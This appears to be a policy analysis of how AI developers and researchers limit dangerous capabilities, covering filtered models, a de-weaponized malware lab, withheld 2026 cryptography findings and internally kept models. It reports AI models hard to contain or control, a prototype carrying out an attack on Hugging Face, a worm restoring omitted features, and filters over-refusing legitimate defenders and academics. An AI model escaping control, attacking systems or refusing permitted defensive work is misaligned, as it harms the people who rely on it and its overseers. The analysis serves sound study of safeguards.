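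Running the same test on both versions gives a better indication. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1, the version the public can buy, scored 55.8%, about one-twelfth lower. The safeguards probably account for most of the difference, since the underlying model is the same.

With Fable 5.1, released in September, cybersecurity interventions per session in Anthropic's coding tool fell by about 60%. Anthropic had made the filter more precise, but it had also changed the rules to let users ask Fable to find software flaws. The drop therefore doesn't mean the filter became 60% more accurate. Requests for penetration testing and exploit writing still go to an Opus model.

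The filter's effectiveness also depends on which model takes over. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and was "generally much less capable than Mythos Preview" at hacking, according to the system card that CyberScoop quotes. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, it sent flagged biology tasks to the newer Opus 5 but still sent cybersecurity tasks to Opus 4.8. There is good reason to upgrade the substitute slowly, because a newer one could be better at hacking than the model Anthropic had been restricting. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on a cybersecurity test with its safeguards off, above the 61.7% of Mythos 5.1.

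### Weapon parts left out of Whetstones

*Whetstones* (Luo, 2026) describes a laboratory in which malware and a detector adapt to each other on a network with no outside connection. The malware, Rove Beetle, learns when to act and when to slow down. It finished its tasks undetected on a machine running four security products, including Microsoft Defender. A generator then produces variants, the detector searches for them, and the results shape the next generation.

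Luo's detector is public, but Rove Beetle itself stays private, apart from its general design and statistics about its behaviour. The version of the generator intended for release omits the encryption that hides the malware's contents, the list of names it uses as disguises, and the working channels through which an attacker would control it. Luo describes these parts as "structurally absent rather than switched off" and says the released code "cannot be rearmed by configuration". It is unclear how much was public when the paper appeared, because Luo describes this version as still in preparation in the ethics section but refers to an already released "de-weaponized" laboratory in the statement on code.

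If a function is left out rather than disabled, anyone who wants it has to rewrite it or find it elsewhere, which rules out people who can only run finished tools. Its absence is also easier to check. A reviewer can confirm that the encryption code isn't there, but if the code is only disabled, the reviewer has to be sure that no combination of settings will turn it back on.

Luo's claim, as worded, is probably true if the files match the description, since no setting can activate code that doesn't exist. But it doesn't rule out re-arming by a programmer. Encryption and remote control are standard features of existing malware, and a list of plausible names is easy to make. The larger obstacle is that Luo also withheld the attack functions and replaced them with stubs, which are placeholders that keep a function's position in the program but do nothing. Stubs let other researchers study how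 the system fits together, but they also show a hostile programmer where the missing pieces belong. An AI coding agent would make the work easier still, as when the Toronto worm restored a feature that its makers had left out.

Luo's ethics section doesn't mention any attempt to re-arm the code. A fairly simple test would be to give the package to several programmers in a sandbox, some with AI help and some without, and measure how long they take to restore it. Luo could publish the times and keep the restored code private. Without such a test, nobody knows whether the missing parts would delay an attacker by an afternoon or several months.

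One success is also enough to undo the protection for everyone. Suppose 20 hostile users download the package and each has a 10% chance of restoring it and sharing the result. The chance that at least one does so is about 88%, and the others can then use the shared copy without knowing how to restore it themselves.

Some of what remains in the package may be useful to attackers too. Luo says the released files include the variants' "genomes", the settings that determine how each behaves. In the fourth generation, one variant survived all three runs and finished its tasks undetected. If its genome is among those files, an attacker who already has malware could learn from it without restoring anything.

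Releasing the detector carries a similar risk. Luo argues that attackers learn slowly because they have to test their ideas on live targets and risk being caught each time. But an attacker with a copy of the detector can practise in private. Luo's design limits this, because each installation learns what is normal on its own machine and an outsider can't copy that exactly. The detector's fixed rules are less protected, because they are the same everywhere.

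The benefit to defenders is uncertain as well. Luo reports that the detector caught Rove Beetle 93% of the time, with 3.84% false alarms. In another test, the full system had the same detection rate but 24.7% false alarms, which would overwhelm most security teams. Even so, publishing the detector and withholding the malware seems sensible, since other researchers can improve the detector only if they can examine it.

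### Four places to set the limit

Developers can limit what an artefact does when they build it, while they train it, before they release it, or by filtering its use. Whether the recipient can restore the missing capabilities depends mainly on whether they have the files.

| Where the limit is set | Example | Recipient with the files | Customer of a hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function never built | Concealment in the Toronto worm | Has to write it | Can't add it to the developer's copy |
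| Function removed before release | Weapon parts of Luo's generator | Has to write it or steal the original | Can't add it to the developer's copy |
| Ability reduced in training | Attempted with Claude Opus 4.7 | Can retrain the model, with uncertain success | Can't retrain it without the developer's permission |
| Requests filtered | Claude Fable | Can run the model without the filter | Has to get past the filter |

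Leaving a function out of the prototype is safer than removing it later, because a thief who breaks into the laboratory can't steal a function that was never built. But this isn't always possible. Luo needed working malware to test the detector, and OpenAI needed a model that would carry out hacking tasks so it could measure the model's hacking ability.

Training is the least understood of the four. A week after announcing Project Glasswing, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities, which means weakening them more than its other abilities. The announcement doesn't include the method, the size of the effect or any loss of other abilities.

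Opus 4.7 was worse at hacking than Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable in general, so that comparison can't show that the reduction worked. The right comparison would be with a copy of Opus 4.7 trained without the reduction. Anthropic also gave Opus 4.7 filters that block prohibited and high-risk requests, so it evidently didn't rely on the reduction alone. Its later Opus models didn't stay weak at hacking, and by October it was calling Opus 5.5 "our most capable cyber model yet".

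A reliable reduction in hacking skill would be most valuable for open-weight models, because a change made in training stays with the files, while a filter on the developer's servers doesn't. But it may be hard to achieve, because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, and a developer may not be able to remove much of one without damaging the other. It also may not last, because whoever downloads the model can train it again. If the model's general programming skill is intact, restoring the hacking skill could take far less work than creating it did. Anthropic's experiment offers no evidence on this because Opus 4.7 is a hosted model whose files customers can't alter.

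Hosting also lets a developer correct mistakes. Anthropic strengthened Fable's filter for every customer at once within three weeks of the Amazon report, whereas Luo can't change a copy that someone has already downloaded. But customers have to trust the company to keep the filter in place, and the public has to trust it to keep the files from being stolen.

### Defenders blocked by the filter

Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model to investigate the July break-in because commercial models refused to help. An investigator has to show a model the attacker's commands and code and ask what they do. A filter that checks only the text can mistake this for an attacker asking for help.

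Anthropic accepts that legitimate high-risk work differs from crime in who is doing it and with whose permission. It also acknowledges that defenders regularly use some techniques it prohibits outright. Its July categories count malware reverse engineering and incident response as benign. Yet in October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page for security professionals, warned that its ordinary models might still interrupt malware analysis.

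Even an accurate filter can block more defenders than attackers if defenders send most of the requests. Suppose 10,000 requests look like hacking and only 100 come from criminals. A filter that catches 99% of the criminal requests and wrongly blocks 10% of the others stops 99 criminal requests and 990 legitimate ones. That may be a good trade if each criminal request could lead to a serious attack and a blocked defender loses only a few minutes, but it is a much worse one if the defender is in the middle of responding to a break-in.

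The value of a refusal also depends on what else attackers can use. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks considers a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw made public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe before anyone else could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it. Likewise, refusing help that a free model will give hinders defenders and barely inconveniences criminals. Hugging Face found an adequate substitute, which suggests that at least some of the help it was refused was available from a free model.

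But Hugging Face is an AI company whose staff know how to choose and run an open-weight model, while a hospital under attack may have no one who can. Fable passes the request to a weaker model, which is better for such users than a flat refusal, though the weaker model may also refuse.

### Looser versions for approved users

The usual reply to this objection is that legitimate users can apply for a version with fewer restrictions. OpenAI has a dedicated cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic lists it at 61% on the test where Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, but the two companies' scores come from different tasks, so they don't show which model is better.

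Anthropic's own approval programme has three levels, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Individuals can apply only for Defense. Applicants prove their identity, describe their work and confirm that they meet security requirements, which get stricter with each level. Anthropic and the US government together review every new applicant for the highest level. Anthropic normally retains data to monitor for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access. It may turn down organisations whose main business isn't defence or whose identity it can't confirm, and it is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

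This answers much of the objection for an organisation that applies early, but less of it for one that discovers the problem during an attack. Anthropic aims to respond to applications within seven business days, and the agents' recorded activity at Hugging Face lasted four and a half days. Many smaller organisations would call in an outside security firm, but the firm needs separate approval to use its access on a customer's systems. Security firms and larger companies would therefore benefit from applying before they need the access.

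Looser versions also bring back the weaknesses of release-gating, but Anthropic can at least monitor how approved users use a hosted model, which it couldn't do if it gave them the files.

Anthropic is also testing a way to help defenders without giving them direct use of Mythos. In *Claude Security*, Mythos scans a customer's code for flaws, and the customer receives only a list of findings and suggested repairs, with no way to ask for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from letting users instruct the model directly, since a hostile user could steer it towards an attack.

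This is capability-scoping through product design, and it could reach far more defenders than a vetting programme can. It still carries risk, because attackers can also use a list of flaws, and the product is safe only if customers scan code they own. It suits code scanning, which has a predictable result, better than the investigation of an unfamiliar attack, where the investigator needs to ask questions the product's designers may not have foreseen.

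## The cryptography findings of 2026 and the case for keeping results back

Luo released malware research with parts missing. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) held back far more of their findings on encryption and published only a warning. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, they said that while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't say which cryptography or how they had attacked it.

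Much of the internet's encryption relies on a mathematical problem that is practically impossible to solve without a secret key. If someone finds a better way to solve it, every system that relies on it becomes weaker, and no single company can fix them all. Each bank, website and device has to switch to encryption based on a different problem.

### What the companies told the government

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that AI companies and the Trump administration had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics that could break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

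On December 2, the NSA publicly urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses don't affect the official US post-quantum standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public. Both companies had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

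Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, describes increasingly dire speculation in the absence of this information, including fears that banks would become vulnerable within days or weeks.

Partial hints made the confusion worse. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, told people to assume that the warning covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common types of encryption. But according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the findings told the Financial Times that they did not compromise RSA-2048, the version that protects most websites. The New York Times then identified elliptic curves as an area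 of concern, the cryptographer Paul Grubbs notes in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026). Anyone trying to rediscover the weakness now has a better idea of where to look, but the people who have to replace their encryption still have no official list of what is affected.

### A pause that the companies haven't announced

Faisal summarises a New York Times report that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In mid-November, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had reportedly told the company's researchers to stop using its AI on problems whose solutions could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

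The joint statement doesn't mention a pause. VandeHei wrote the next day that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied, but *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped the work. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on December 8 the NSA disputed the reports of its request. These accounts may be less contradictory than they look, since companies can stop work for now while opposing a rule that would make them stop. But so far the public has only unnamed sources for the pause and no official account of its terms.

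Permanent rules may follow. The NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive research, limits on what customers can do with commercial models, and early access to discoveries for itself. Governments have regulated security research too broadly before. Happe and colleagues describe a 2013 change to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export agreement, that put intrusion software under the same kind of controls as conventional weapons. The change hindered researchers who shared information about flaws across borders. After protests, the US declined to apply it as written, and negotiators narrowed it.

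### Goldwasser's case for continuing the research

Anthropic and OpenAI cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports telling the authorities first about discoveries that threaten systems in use and allowing time to assess and fix the problem. She objects to slowing the research that leads to such discoveries. People trust an encryption method because experts have tried to break it and failed, so less research would give them less reason to trust it. She also doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain mathematics, and says a slowdown at legitimate laboratories won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

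Goldwasser discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Her argument doesn't depend on that interest, and others have reached similar conclusions. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, warns that limits on finding weaknesses could leave US consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

The best reason to pause the research is that nobody can steal a result that doesn't exist yet. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the laboratories' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, estimates that stopping the three leading laboratories would gain between a few months and a year or two. But during that time the government would not know what was about to break. Models would also keep improving at mathematics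 in general, so results might arrive very quickly if the research resumed.

The disagreement therefore depends on how well the companies can guard a result and how far behind their rivals are. A pause protects people if the companies' security is poor and their rivals are years behind, but if the rivals are only months behind, it mostly gives defenders less warning. Goldwasser assumes something closer to the second case, and the evidence on rediscovery supports that assumption.

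### Four things to keep back

"Withholding" can refer to very different decisions. Researchers may withhold what is weak, how to attack it, the tools for the attack, or the model that found the weakness.

| Kept back | Example | What outsiders can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The names of the standards affected by the December weaknesses | Judge the danger or decide which systems to replace first |
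| Method | The mathematics of those attacks | Check the reasoning or look for a defence |
| Code or prompts | The Toronto worm's code | Repeat the experiment |
| Model | The unreleased models that found the weaknesses | Test what else the model can discover |

Keeping back the method or the code may achieve little if people know that the weakness exists. Someone who knows that a problem has a weakness could ask a strong enough model to find the method and then write the code. To protect the December findings, the companies therefore also have to control what their customers can ask.

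Anthropic announced such controls on December 8. Grubbs quotes its new policy, which bans using Claude to develop new ways to break widely used cryptography or to solve the mathematical problems behind it. The ban applies even to security professionals whom Anthropic has approved. Anthropic expects the new safeguards to affect fewer than 6 in every 100,000 sessions with its Opus models, but as with Fable's filter, an average over all sessions is a poor measure of the effect on specialists. The company admits that the safeguards may block the design of new cryptography and some work in number theory.

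Grubbs says colleagues have already had ordinary academic requests refused. He fears large companies will negotiate exceptions while start-ups and universities get none. Engineers also need to understand an attack to judge which systems it threatens, so a broad filter could slow the repairs the NSA is asking for.

### Publishing scores in place of the tests

Researchers can sometimes share a result while withholding almost everything behind it. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) measured whether AI agents are better at attacking flawed software or at repairing it. Landolt, a co-author, had earlier relied on a language model's estimates of these abilities in a game-theory study of release timing.

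The team ran agents in five private software environments. Some contained flaws that the team had reported but the developers hadn't yet fixed. Naming the software would have pointed attackers to those flaws. It could also have spoiled the test, because a model that has read a published solution may recall it. The team therefore replaced the names with labels and withheld the private test inputs and the detailed scoring rules. It published average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

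| Environment | Attack score | Repair score | Better at |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENV-A | 0.333 | 0.500 | Repair |
| ENV-B | 0.324 | 0.379 | Repair |
| ENV-C | 0.190 | 0.000 | Attack |
| ENV-D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 | Attack |
| ENV-D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 | Attack |

Outsiders can't tell whether the two zeros mean that the agents couldn't repair the software or that the scoring programs were too strict. The researchers wrote and reviewed those programs themselves. They also chose software in their own areas of expertise, so readers can't judge how typical the flaws are. Attack and repair are scored by different criteria, so it is risky to treat a gap between them as a measure of whether attackers or defenders are winning.

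Heldt and colleagues also ran a similar comparison on 209 flaws that were already public, which gives readers firmer evidence because another team could attempt the same test. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 at 167 attacks and 120 repairs. An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, did better at repair than attack, with 175 repairs and 161 attacks, though that difference could be due to chance. The public results are mixed in much the same way as the private ones, which makes the private scores more believable but doesn't confirm them.

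The two reasons for secrecy also last for different lengths of time. Publishing a flaw does little harm once developers have repaired it and users have installed the repair. But a private test is useful only while its answers stay private, so researchers may never want to release it.

A withheld prompt caused a similar problem in 2024, when Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested an agent on 15 known flaws. The agent used GPT-4 and a published description of each flaw, and it exploited 87% of them. The team left the agent's prompt out of the paper and offered it on request. Researchers who wrote their own prompt and got a lower score couldn't know whether the original claim was wrong or their prompt was worse. Later work makes the claim easy to believe. The Toronto worm, for example, also used published information to exploit recent flaws, but it used a different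 model on different flaws, so it doesn't reproduce the 87% result.

### Full publication, private warning or silence

Security researchers have long argued about what to do with a dangerous discovery. As Happe and colleagues describe the dispute, supporters of full disclosure publish a flaw or tool openly so that defenders know about it and have to act. Software makers prefer responsible disclosure, in which researchers tell the affected party privately, agree on time for a repair, and publish afterwards. A researcher can also keep the discovery secret.

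Anthropic has handled its cryptographic results differently depending on how dangerous they were. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use. In November, according to Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026), Anthropic privately shared a theoretical attack on the lattice mathematics behind two post-quantum standards and published the work on November 30. It withheld the method only in December, when the weaknesses were in cryptography that people already rely on.

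The main problem with keeping results back is that others may discover them independently. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, although they haven't said whether these were the same ones. Mowshowitz quotes a prediction that open-weight Chinese models will make such discoveries six to nine months after the leading US laboratories, but he puts the delay closer to 12 months. Both figures are guesses, and outsiders don't know when the delay began because the companies have refused to publish their discovery dates.

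A secret can lose its value quickly. Suppose five outside groups each have an independent 5% chance per month of finding the weakness. The chance that at least one has found it is about 79% after six months and about 95% after a year. If a company stayed silent for that year, defenders would have had no warning, and another group would probably have found the weakness anyway. Giving a warning also has a downside, because the five groups would learn from it that there is something to find, as criminals learned from the Toronto announcement that a worm was feasible.

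The time needed for repairs is a strong reason against immediate full publication. The move to quantum-resistant encryption has been under way since about 2016, according to The Information's *NSA Advises Immediate Switch to Post-Quantum Cryptography After AI Findings*. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door* that the first US standards appeared only in 2024 and that government deadlines run to 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027. Many organisations will take much longer, and full publication would leave them exposed in the meantime.

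A software patch shows attackers where the flaw was, but replacing the whole mathematical basis of an encryption system reveals nothing about what was wrong with the old one. The NSA could therefore tell everyone to start switching to new encryption without giving away the weakness.

The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later, and new encryption can't protect messages they have copied. Publishing an attack on the old encryption could therefore do harm even after every system has moved to the new one, for as long as the copied messages remain sensitive. This is a reason to withhold a cryptographic attack for longer than a software flaw.

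The strongest argument for publication is that it lets outsiders check the claim. Because Anthropic had published the lattice attack, Goldwasser could explain that it would need a quantum computer of astronomical power. Nobody outside the small group with access can do the same for the December findings. British officials have confirmed that an undisclosed discovery exists and poses no immediate threat, which helps a little, but the public doesn't know how thoroughly they examined it.

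The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers the key. Nobody can check the AES attack this way, because it only somewhat shortens a calculation that is still too long to finish. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert still has to confirm that it proves the right statement. If the December weaknesses are also partial improvements, the companies can't demonstrate them by breaking something in public.

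In March 2026, Google announced a quantum algorithm that could break a form of elliptic-curve encryption with far smaller machines than experts had expected, though still much larger than any that exist. It kept the algorithm secret and published a zero-knowledge proof, a technique for showing that a claim is true without revealing the evidence. Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that a team led by Keegan Ryan soon found a fault in the proof. The same technique would also "prove" that a quantum computer could break the encryption without performing any logical operations, which is impossible. Google corrected the proof in April, but the algorithm had stayed secret for only a few days.

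The fault was in Google's version of the technique, so a better version might work for other findings. But outsiders found the mistake only because Google had given them something to examine. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered nothing similar, and the government's assurance is hard to treat as a substitute because the NSA also breaks codes and could benefit from knowing about a weakness first.

Warning the affected parties first is the best of the three choices for the December findings. Silence would probably have failed within a year or two, and full publication would have exposed systems that need years to change. But responsible disclosure is supposed to end in publication, and the companies have given no date or condition for publishing. They could let a few independent cryptographers examine the work now, and commit to reviewing at fixed intervals whether to keep it secret. Happe and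 colleagues suggest a similar safeguard for dangerous AI hacking research, a specialised board that would assess the risk before publication.

### Models kept inside the company

The companies are also considering whether to keep back the models themselves. Axios reported on November 24 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

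OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Keeping a model for internal use stops criminals from buying access to it. But it doesn't change the chance that the model escapes on any given run, and the company may run the model more often if it uses it for its own research. OpenAI had never intended to release the prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

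The model's files could also be stolen. The thief would have no filters to get past and could use the model to search for the same weaknesses in encryption, even if the company had kept every finding and method secret. Mowshowitz describes how an attacker could also break encryption first and then use that break to steal the files.

An internal model also gets less scrutiny. Customers, independent researchers and rival companies find faults in public models that the developers missed, but they can't test an internal one. The government can make up for some of this lost scrutiny. VandeHei says the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. The administration has not explained why it keeps this process secret, and outsiders can't tell what was wrong with those models or whether the companies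 still use them internally.
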